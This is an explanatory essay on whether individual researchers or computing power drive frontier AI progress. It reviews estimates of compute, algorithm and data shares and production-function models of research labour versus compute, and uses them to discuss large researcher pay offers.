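# Do Individual Researchers Drive AI Progress, and What Do Record Pay Packages Show?

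## What it means to say that a person drives AI progress

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The few companies competing to build these models have reportedly offered individual researchers hundreds of millions of dollars each, yet by several measurements, most of the gains at the frontier come from computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), for example, attributes the gains primarily to larger training runs and only modestly to better methods. Whether the pay can make sense if the measurements are right depends on what it means for a person to "drive" progress, which depends on how companies make these models.

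### How companies make a frontier model

Current models are neural networks, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, divides their development into stages. Staff first collect text, images and other data, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a standard form. In the next stage, pretraining, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Researchers track the base model's quality through the pretraining loss, a measure of how well it compresses text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared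 Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), calls the loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Developers then refine the base model in post-training. They train it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer. Post-training needs a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour. Finally, engineers build a product around the model and keep updating it after release. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface and web access. Since early 2025, post-training and letting models compute for longer before they answer have contributed more to improvement than size alone. The labour-heavy part of the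 process has therefore become more important.

Before the final training run that produces a released model, a company tests ideas at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that 9.6% of the approximately $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went to the final runs of released models. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

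Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the usual figure for it counts the final run alone. Experiment compute is the computing power that a company spends on testing ideas. The two can move in opposite directions. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts its total research compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the field.)

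Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same performance with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures it as extra capability from the same compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a lab uses four times as much training compute and a new method doubles efficiency, effective compute rises eightfold.

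That multiplication simplifies things. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes, it treats a better method as equally helpful at every scale, and there is evidence that methods improve faster at frontier scale than at small scale. The word "algorithmic" may also mislead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of this progress comes from better data, in which case some of the credit that seems to belong to inventors should go to the people who cleaned and selected the training text.

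### Who does what in a lab

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training runs. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out what to try next. Many people do some of both. The engineering is far from routine. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, describes staff who manage clusters of chips on a scale that nobody had handled before.

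Seniority changes how much of the problem a person gets to define. At Anthropic, a new employee might fix a faulty button because someone asked. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should work on. A research lead at this level directs other people's time and a good part of the company's chips. Ted Moskovitz, for instance, runs an Anthropic team named Science of Scaling. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, he describes its job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models". In practice, the team runs experiments to reduce the uncertainty before the company commits the compute.

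People who do such work learn things that are hard to write down. Chinese researchers speak of a "recipe", which covers the size of the model, the mix of data, the route that training takes and the tricks that matter. Companies poach people to get this knowledge, according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the contest for AI staff by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

AI now does much of the execution. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic says humans still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. People usually call this research taste or research judgement, meaning skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth the compute. Arguments about star researchers in late 2026 are mostly about that skill, and much less about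 who writes the best code.

### Three meanings of "drive"

People who say that something drives progress are often referring to its share of a measured gain. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimated such shares by timing people on consulting, data analysis and management tasks as they worked with successive models. It measured the total time saved as newer models appeared, estimated how much larger training compute alone would have saved, and credited the remainder to algorithmic progress. Compute accounted for about 56% of the saving and algorithms for about 44%. Economists call such a remainder a Solow residual, after Robert Solow, who attributed economic growth that capital and labour could not explain to technical progress.

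The compute and algorithms shares of AI progress each combine human work and computing power. Somebody had to design a run that could use the extra compute without failing, and researchers needed chips to find out which new methods worked. The remainder is a catch-all that includes whatever users learned about handling the models. Some calculations leave people out entirely. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the speed at which methods improve depends on how good they already are and on experiment compute, with no separate term for researchers. An equation like that can't be used to measure an individual's contribution.

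One can also ask about a person's counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person. The answer depends heavily on who one assumes would have taken their place.

An employer setting pay cares about a researcher's marginal product, the extra output it would gain by adding that researcher to the staff and chips it already has. This depends on the firm's size, its rivals and its existing staff, so the same researcher can have a different marginal product at every company that makes an offer.

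An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose that a lab's new model needs both a large cluster of chips and a team of ten. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that a team can't test its ideas without chips, and that there is nothing useful to run on the chips without a team. Removing either the cluster or the team would mean no model, so each is "100% responsible". The total is 200%, which is not a problem as long as nobody reads the figures as shares of a single whole.

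Now suppose that over the year the lab quadrupled its training compute, while the team found a method that made each operation four times as effective. Effective compute rose sixteenfold. Because the two factors are equal, compute and algorithms would each be credited with half the gain. The team's lead came up with the method. If she had never joined, the lab would have hired the next-best candidate, who would have found the same method a month later. Her counterfactual contribution is therefore one month. It may be smaller for the rest of the world, because if a rival was two weeks behind with the same idea, users would have waited only two weeks without her.

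If a research lead can bring out a new model a month sooner than the next-best candidate could, and that model earns $10 million a day more than the old one, hiring her is worth about $300 million to the lab. At a lab with a hundredth of the sales, the same month is worth $3 million. If the large lab already employed an equally good lead, adding her might bring the model forward by only three days, worth $30 million. Her ability is the same in all three cases. A lab can therefore have reason to make her a very large offer even if most of the measured gain comes from compute, and the offer doesn't show that progress would have stopped without her.

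### Two positions

On one view, progress follows compute and would continue at much the same pace without any given person. Supporters can cite the measurements of the frontier and evidence that better methods come partly from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many measured gains in efficiency may come from growing compute budgets, because a few important changes help more as training runs get larger. Similarly, Anthropic says that ideas as large as the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart, and that in between staff scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. (Anthropic sells models that do this kind of work, so it has some interest in the description.) On this view, people matter a great deal as a group, but if one of them had not fixed a given fault, a colleague or a competitor soon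 would have.

Another argument is that the effect of faster engineering on AI progress is diluted. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that AI tools make engineering 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour behind algorithmic progress, which also depends on experiment compute, and AI progress as a whole also depends on training compute and data. If a 60% gain in engineering speed has so little effect on the total, one exceptionally fast engineer barely changes it. However, the estimate covers only the speed of engineering, not the choice of what to build.

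The opposing view starts from that choice and holds that a few people with rare judgement determine what the compute yields. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) states this view most clearly. Labs do not have enough compute to test everything. If a lab can run ten large experiments at a time, a very good researcher might get insights from two of them and an exceptional one from three. Hiring more very good researchers does little to close the gap, because they get the same two insights. The exceptional researcher may also be able to pull off a "yolo run", a training run that makes many ambitious changes at once based on intuition, where most people would have to test each change separately. These numbers are illustrative, and Epoch AI says it knows of no good way to quantify researcher quality.

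Small differences in researchers' judgement can be worth a lot of money because AI companies spend so much on computing power. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $40 billion a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a quarter of that annual spending went to research, a person whose choices made the research compute 1% more productive would be worth about $100 million a year to the company.

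It is much less certain how rare such people are. The venture capitalist in the Brookings commentary repeats one technologist's guess that maybe 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number has grown. A headhunter quoted by 华尔街见闻 says 200 people in China can lead a large pretraining run. Both figures are impressions from inside the market, and headhunters profit from scarcity. Some of the apparent scarcity of judgement could also come from limited access to compute, since only a few companies own enough chips and data for anyone to practise on.

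Both sides can accept that a lab needs both chips and people. They disagree about how long the delay would be, which the invented case above puts at a month. Someone who thinks progress follows compute expects the delay to be short almost every time, because several labs with similar clusters are trying similar things. Someone who believes some researchers have rare judgement expects that the next-best candidate would sometimes have committed the cluster to the wrong run and lost the lab the whole training cycle.

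## How much of the gain comes from compute, algorithms and data

Published measurements of compute's share of recent progress range from about 40% to almost 90%. Much of the disagreement comes from choices about method, which can produce quite different shares from the same data. These choices affect how valuable researchers look, because people tend to credit researchers with the remainder attributed to algorithms.

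### Dividing a gain into shares

Effective compute is a product, and a product has no obvious shares. Logarithms get around this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If training compute grows by a factor C and the efficiency of the methods by a factor E, compute's share of the growth is

log C / (log C + log E)

and the rest goes to efficiency. There is a practical reason to count this way. Once one corrects for the fact that no score can pass 100%, test scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so every tenfold increase buys about the same improvement. As long as that holds, a share of the growth in effective compute is also a share of the gain in capability.

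If compute grows 5,000-fold and efficiency 7.5-fold, the natural logarithms are 8.52 and 2.01, so compute gets 81% of the credit and efficiency 19%. The factor of 5,000 counts for only about four times as much as the factor of 7.5 because logarithms compress large numbers. If compute instead grows fourfold in one year and efficiency sixfold, the logarithms are 1.39 and 1.79, so compute gets 44% and efficiency 56%.

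Both pairs of numbers come from published research.

### The case for compute

The first pair comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of MIT, who in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's training compute as six operations for every parameter (an adjustable weight) and every token (a fragment of training text). Their measure of ability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted a regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the score when the other factors stay the same:

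ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the score, adjusted for lucky guesses, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The 0.79 means that ten times as much compute multiplies those odds by about 2.2, so a model that scored 50% would be expected to score about 69%.

The period effect measures progress that all developers share, such as published methods that everybody adopts. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, measures what one company does better than the others with the same compute. The remainder is specific to the individual model. Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have had the same effect. The last period's effect was 0.69, or 0.88 of a tenfold increase, so reaching a given score in early 2023 took 7.5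 times as much compute as in late 2024.

The most efficient developers got as much from their compute as small developers would have got with about 61 times as much. For DeepSeek, the factor was only 2.3. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for release period.

This regression produces two sets of percentages that are easily confused. The first set shows how much of the variation in scores among the 809 models each factor accounts for. It is calculated with the Shapley method, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and credits each with its average improvement to the fit. Compute accounts for 32% of the variation across all the models, and 45% among those of ten major developers. Shared progress accounts for 3% to 10%, depending on the sample, and developer effects for 14%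 to 34%. In the full sample, 47% remains unexplained.

The other set explains how good the best model of each period is, and the figure of 80% to 90% comes from it. Compute explained 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two. More compute alone would have raised them by 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of company 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which lowered them by 1.3.

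The 5,000-fold rise in compute is the ratio between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, and it is the weakest number in the argument. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, nineteen months before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the comparison starts from a model well behind the frontier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) cites an estimate that the compute of notable models had been growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, compute would have grown about ninefold in nineteen months, and it would deserve almost the same share of the credit as the 7.5-fold gain in efficiency.

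GPT-4.5's compute is also an outsider's guess. Mertens and colleagues took figures for 16 models, including large proprietary ones, from the website LifeArchitect because the companies don't publish them. When they repeated the analysis without those models, scale still ranked first, but this also removed many of the frontier models. The guess for GPT-4.5 affects the result less than the starting point. If it is ten times too high, compute grew 500-fold and its share of the gain falls only to 76%.

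Their result also depends on which models go into the regression. They ran it separately on the 61 major-developer models with above-median compute. In that group, ten times as much compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, and the last period's effect is 0.80. The same conversion gives a 51-fold gain from shared progress. Even with the 5,000-fold rise in compute, compute then accounts for 68% of the gain and shared progress for 32%. The sample is small, but these models most resemble the frontier.

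### The case for algorithms

The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A single test is of little use over several years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale. The calculation gives every model a capability and every test a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the expected score. They then related capability to training compute:

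capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that differ only in compute, so k was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which applied one training recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, each year the same capability took about a sixth of the compute it had taken the year before.

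Overall frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Better methods supplied about 0.3 units, or 54%. Compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, close to the trend among notable models, would supply the other 0.25. So the 44% to 56% split fits their other results.

The uncertainty is very large, though. The Llama 2 models give a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold, which with fourfold compute growth would put algorithms' share between 0% and 74%. In the wider literature, Epoch AI found yearly estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its best guess was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimates vary partly because some methods treat all labs as equally good at any one time. One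 critic calculated that this could make an estimate up to nine times too high.

Companies have better numbers but seldom share them. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that progress at the frontier is less closely tied to compute than people expect, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Both men still regard compute as essential to research.

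The disclosed limit covers post-training as well as pretraining, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*. But a reply to that post noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more, and these matter most for the frontier. McCandlish also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data. If that is true, the result may not carry over to other labs.

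Outside estimates of training compute can be far off. The guess for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is forty times the ceiling that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. In early 2025, after Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told him that the model did not count as a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. When analysts overestimate the compute of new models, they credit compute with gains that came from better methods.

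Training compute for individual models may no longer be growing fourfold a year. According to You, Anthropic's total compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but that money also pays for experiments and for serving users, so it can't stand in for the training compute of one model. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute. If training compute only doubles in a year while efficiency rises sixfold, algorithms account for 72% of the gain. If training compute stays flat, they account for all of it by definition.

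### Methods that pay off only at scale

All these splits assume that a better method helps equally at every size of training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption. They took an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find where the gain came from.

They first removed the modern components from a small Transformer, one at a time and then together, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same result. Most components individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement. The actual improvement from all of them together was 7.9-fold, because some components have overlapping effects. Even with published estimates added for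 innovations they had not tested, the total was below 100-fold at small scale.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. It was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 levels. They found one other change that mattered more at scale, the 2022 discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this gave another 3.7-fold gain. Measured in logarithms, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain they could reconstruct. The original estimate was 6.5 times larger, and better data may explain the difference.

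The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Its largest Transformers had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objected that the first version extended its results five orders of magnitude beyond its actual runs. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow their gap with Transformers.

If the finding is even roughly right, it creates a problem for dividing credit among compute, algorithms and data. The Transformer's advantage grew from 77-fold to 352-fold between 2017 and 2023 because training runs got larger, but the logarithmic split still attributes the increase to algorithms.

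Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A mixture-of-experts network, which uses only part of itself for each input, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Measured in logarithms, the same method's efficiency gain is more than fourteen times as large at the larger scale.

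How much this distorts a measurement depends on the period it covers. In Davidson's second example, a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ a year later. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the lab reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. At 10²⁵ operations, the new methods might have given only a 2.5-fold gain. The exaggeration is modest over a year, but it can make up most of the measured gain over a decade in which compute grew ten-million-fold.

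Whether a measurement shows any progress can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. Its advantage over ordinary Transformers is a constant factor of two, so the yearly gain against that baseline is zero.

The table applies the logarithmic formula to the main estimates.

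| Estimate | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Share of compute | Share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | 5,000× | 7.5× | 81% | 19% |
| The same efficiency gain, with compute growing 4.1× a year for 19 months | 9.3× | 7.5× | 53% | 47% |
| Earlier estimate that Gundlach and colleagues tested, 2012 to 2023 | 10,000,000× | 22,000× | 62% | 38% |
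| Ho and colleagues, one year, with fourfold compute | 4× | 6× | 44% | 56% |
| Epoch AI's best guess, one year, with fourfold compute | 4× | 10× | 38% | 62% |

### Training after pretraining, and the choice of test

Part of the remaining conflict comes from a change in the pace of progress in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a running version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the index combines two separate speedups. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast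 in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both changes may reflect the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning.

Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their sample because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering, and their data stop in March 2025. These limits probably explain why the period effect is almost the same for the middle period (0.70) and the last (0.69). That would suggest shared progress stopped in mid-2024, when by other measures it was speeding up. Putting the ten models back makes the frontier depend less on scale, although scale remains the largest factor.

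Pretraining loss also misses gains from reinforcement learning because, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Algorithms can't be credited with all of that gain, because reinforcement learning also takes compute. Nobody outside the companies knows how much, and Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. By one estimate, switching to reasoning models gave the same gain as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but at a much higher cost per answer.

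The results also depend on the test. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with a set of hard mathematics problems, scale's share of the gain at the frontier fell from 75% to 73% over the period instead of rising. Shared progress grew from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer widened from 41-fold to 186-fold, presumably because some companies had trained for mathematics. Similarly, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their general capability predicted, and worse on a test that uses images. A company that puts its best people on coding can make a lot of progress that barely shows up on a general knowledge test. Conversely, developers who train specifically for popular tests will look more efficient than they are.

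### Where the data goes

None of these methods counts data separately. In Mertens and colleagues' formula, compute is proportional to the number of training tokens, so more text counts as scale. Better text counts as shared progress if everyone has it, as secret sauce if one company has it, and as part of the remainder if it went into only one model.

This may account for some of the largest gaps between developers. Microsoft and Nvidia have the highest efficiency factors, both around 60. Microsoft's Phi models trained largely on synthetic text, much of it written by stronger models. Nvidia made its Minitron 4B, the smallest model in the sample to reach a score of 15%, by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller version on the original's outputs, which is known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of the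 training compute. But the formula counts only the tokens that the small model processed, not the compute used to train the model it learned from. Part of a 61-fold lead in efficiency may therefore come from compute used to train other models.

Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models for this reason, but b still combines ordinary improvements in data with better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and considered the published estimate, a gain of up to threefold, too uncertain to include. They scored their models by how well the models predicted text. Such scores are hard to compare between models trained on different datasets, so their results hardly reflect gains from better data.

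Patel and Han (the first author is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel) tried to separate the effects of data and algorithms in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained a model with every recipe on every collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended to a far larger collection filtered by a trained classifier. At 10¹⁹ training operations, the better data was worth a 12-fold gain in compute and the better recipes a 3.7-fold gain, so data accounts for 66% of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. The two hardly interacted, so a lab could have had most of the benefit of one without the other.

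The models were tiny, trained with about a millionth of the compute of a frontier run, and the tests were easy. Patel and Han think that careful filtering matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste, and that a large model may do better with more text, even if its quality is lower. They also measured a combined gain of only 1.57-fold a year, well below what other studies find for the field. The 66% is therefore good evidence that data can dominate, but weak evidence that it does at the frontier.

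In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge reached a similar conclusion from the industry's behaviour. He attributed progress from 2022 to 2024 largely to larger models and more data, but saw signs that changes in method had begun to matter more, both in network design and in the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights. He also argued that reinforcement learning started to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to find right answers by chance, largely because of better data.

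The contribution of purchased data is the hardest to isolate in any of the calculations. Epoch AI puts OpenAI and Anthropic's spending on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, in the billions of dollars, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Patel and Han didn't test such data. It adds very little to the count of operations but can raise scores a lot, so a regression can't distinguish its effect from that of a better algorithm. When a lab pays thousands of specialists to write and grade problems, the resulting gain is therefore counted together with the gain from its best researchers' work.

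### Credit for algorithms and credit for people

The algorithms column doesn't isolate researchers' contribution, because it also includes the effects of experiment compute, purchased data, and the extra gains that older methods produce in larger runs.

Some of the gain credited to compute also comes from skilled work. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, chips run out of memory and communication between them slows everything down. Patel and Han suspect that research on model design helped mainly by removing such obstacles so that labs could use more compute. If an engineer makes a run of 10²⁶ operations possible where only 10²⁵ worked before, C rises tenfold and E stays the same, so the logarithmic split credits the whole increase to compute.

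So a lab can't determine the value of its researchers from either the 19% or the 56%. It would need to know how much efficiency grows when it adds only researchers, and how much when it adds only chips.

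## How researchers and computing power combine to produce better algorithms

Economists separate the effects of two inputs with a production function, a formula that relates the amounts of inputs to the amount of output. In research on algorithms, the main inputs are labour and computing power for experiments. How much another researcher adds depends on how easily labour can substitute for computing power.

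A team that is short of chips can partly make up for it by thinking harder before each experiment, testing at a smaller scale or stopping failing runs early. How much this helps depends on the problem. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, compares innovation to a search over unknown terrain. If every idea is an independent random draw, researchers cannot pick out the good ones in advance, and progress depends on the number of tests. If the terrain has some structure, researchers can use results in one place to predict results elsewhere, so thinking can replace much of the testing.

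### The production function

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the speed at which a company's methods improve as

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the current methods, K is research compute and L is research labour. F combines K and L into a single quantity of research input. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent φ captures the effect of past progress. If φ is below 1, each further proportional gain is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for teams duplicating each other's work when many people work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, doubling the research input raises the speed of progress by only 41%.

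The function F has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a lab that minimises its research costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

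When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a lab can keep raising its research input by adding only one of them. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding only one pushes the research input towards a ceiling. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is zero, research input equals whichever of the two is scarcer, just as a haulage firm with ten lorries gains nothing from an eleventh driver.

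In this example, compute has a weight of 0.7 and labour 0.3, and K, L and F are measured relative to the lab's current levels, so all three start at 1. The lab increases its number of researchers tenfold but buys no chips. At an elasticity of 2.58, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.61, and research input rises to (0.7 + 0.3 × 10^0.61)^1.63, or about 2.9 times its old level. The table shows the results for other elasticities, and for a lab that buys chips but hires nobody.

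| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with ten times the researchers | Research input with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.9× | 6.6× |
| 1 | 2.0× | 5.0× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 2.7× |
| 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |

Ten times as many researchers with ten times as much computing power gives ten times the research input in every row. At an elasticity of 0.5, if computing power stays fixed, even an unlimited number of researchers could not raise research input above 1.43 times its starting level.

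The elasticity matters much less for a single hire. With these weights, 1% more researchers add about 0.3% more research input at any elasticity above zero. Even at 0.1, where ten times the staff would add only 4%, the first extra 1% of staff adds 0.29%. The weight on labour determines the value of a small addition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that in a lab that minimises its costs, this weight equals labour's share of research spending. It also cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, so 0.3 is a reasonable figure.

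### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what companies bought. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the amount of compute per employee should rise according to

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. The elasticity is then the slope of a line through the data. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 firm-years (one company in one year each), and allowed for lasting differences between the companies. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour easy substitutes.

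This version of the model takes no account of the size of the frontier model. A method that works in a tiny network may fail in a large one, so a lab that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a version that replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments the lab could afford:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller tests. If they can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size of the final run, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero implies that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more frontier-size experiments.

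An example with invented numbers shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a lab responds by using a hundred times as much research compute per employee. In the simpler version, a tenfold change in relative price has led to a hundredfold change in the ratio of compute to labor, so σ is 2. Now suppose the lab's largest training run also grew a hundredfold. A frontier-size experiment then costs ten times as much as before relative to wages, yet the lab still runs the same number per employee, so σ is 0.

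The real data follow this pattern. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages. Which estimate is right therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments near the size of the final run. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, which suggests that they sometimes do, but many improvements also show up in small runs.

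The near-zero estimate rests on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 was a third of its training compute spending, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits so closely, accounting for 98% of the variation.

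The ratio may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Josh You that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiment compute as on final training runs that year. A wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates as long as it stays constant, but both estimates could be wrong if spending on experiments grew faster than spending on final runs.

The labour data are not much better. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include operations and product staff. That causes no bias if researchers remained a constant share of employees, but their share may fall when a company starts selling a chatbot to the public and needs people to sell and support it. Company accounts gave reliable wage data only for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and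 news reports, and assumed that salary was 40% of total pay. They also treated all employees as equally good, so their estimates can't show what an exceptional researcher adds.

Whitfill and Wu reran the analysis in several ways. The simpler version gave 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, 2.30 with DeepMind alone, and 0.89 with compute prices calculated differently. The last figure would make compute and labour mild complements. The version with frontier experiments never gave a figure above 0.13. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive.

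Older work provides more evidence about the weights. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimated a production function for ideas in two computer vision tasks and found that deep-learning research depends notably more on capital than traditional research does. This supports a large weight on compute, although a lab that relies heavily on chips could still find it easy to replace some of them with people.

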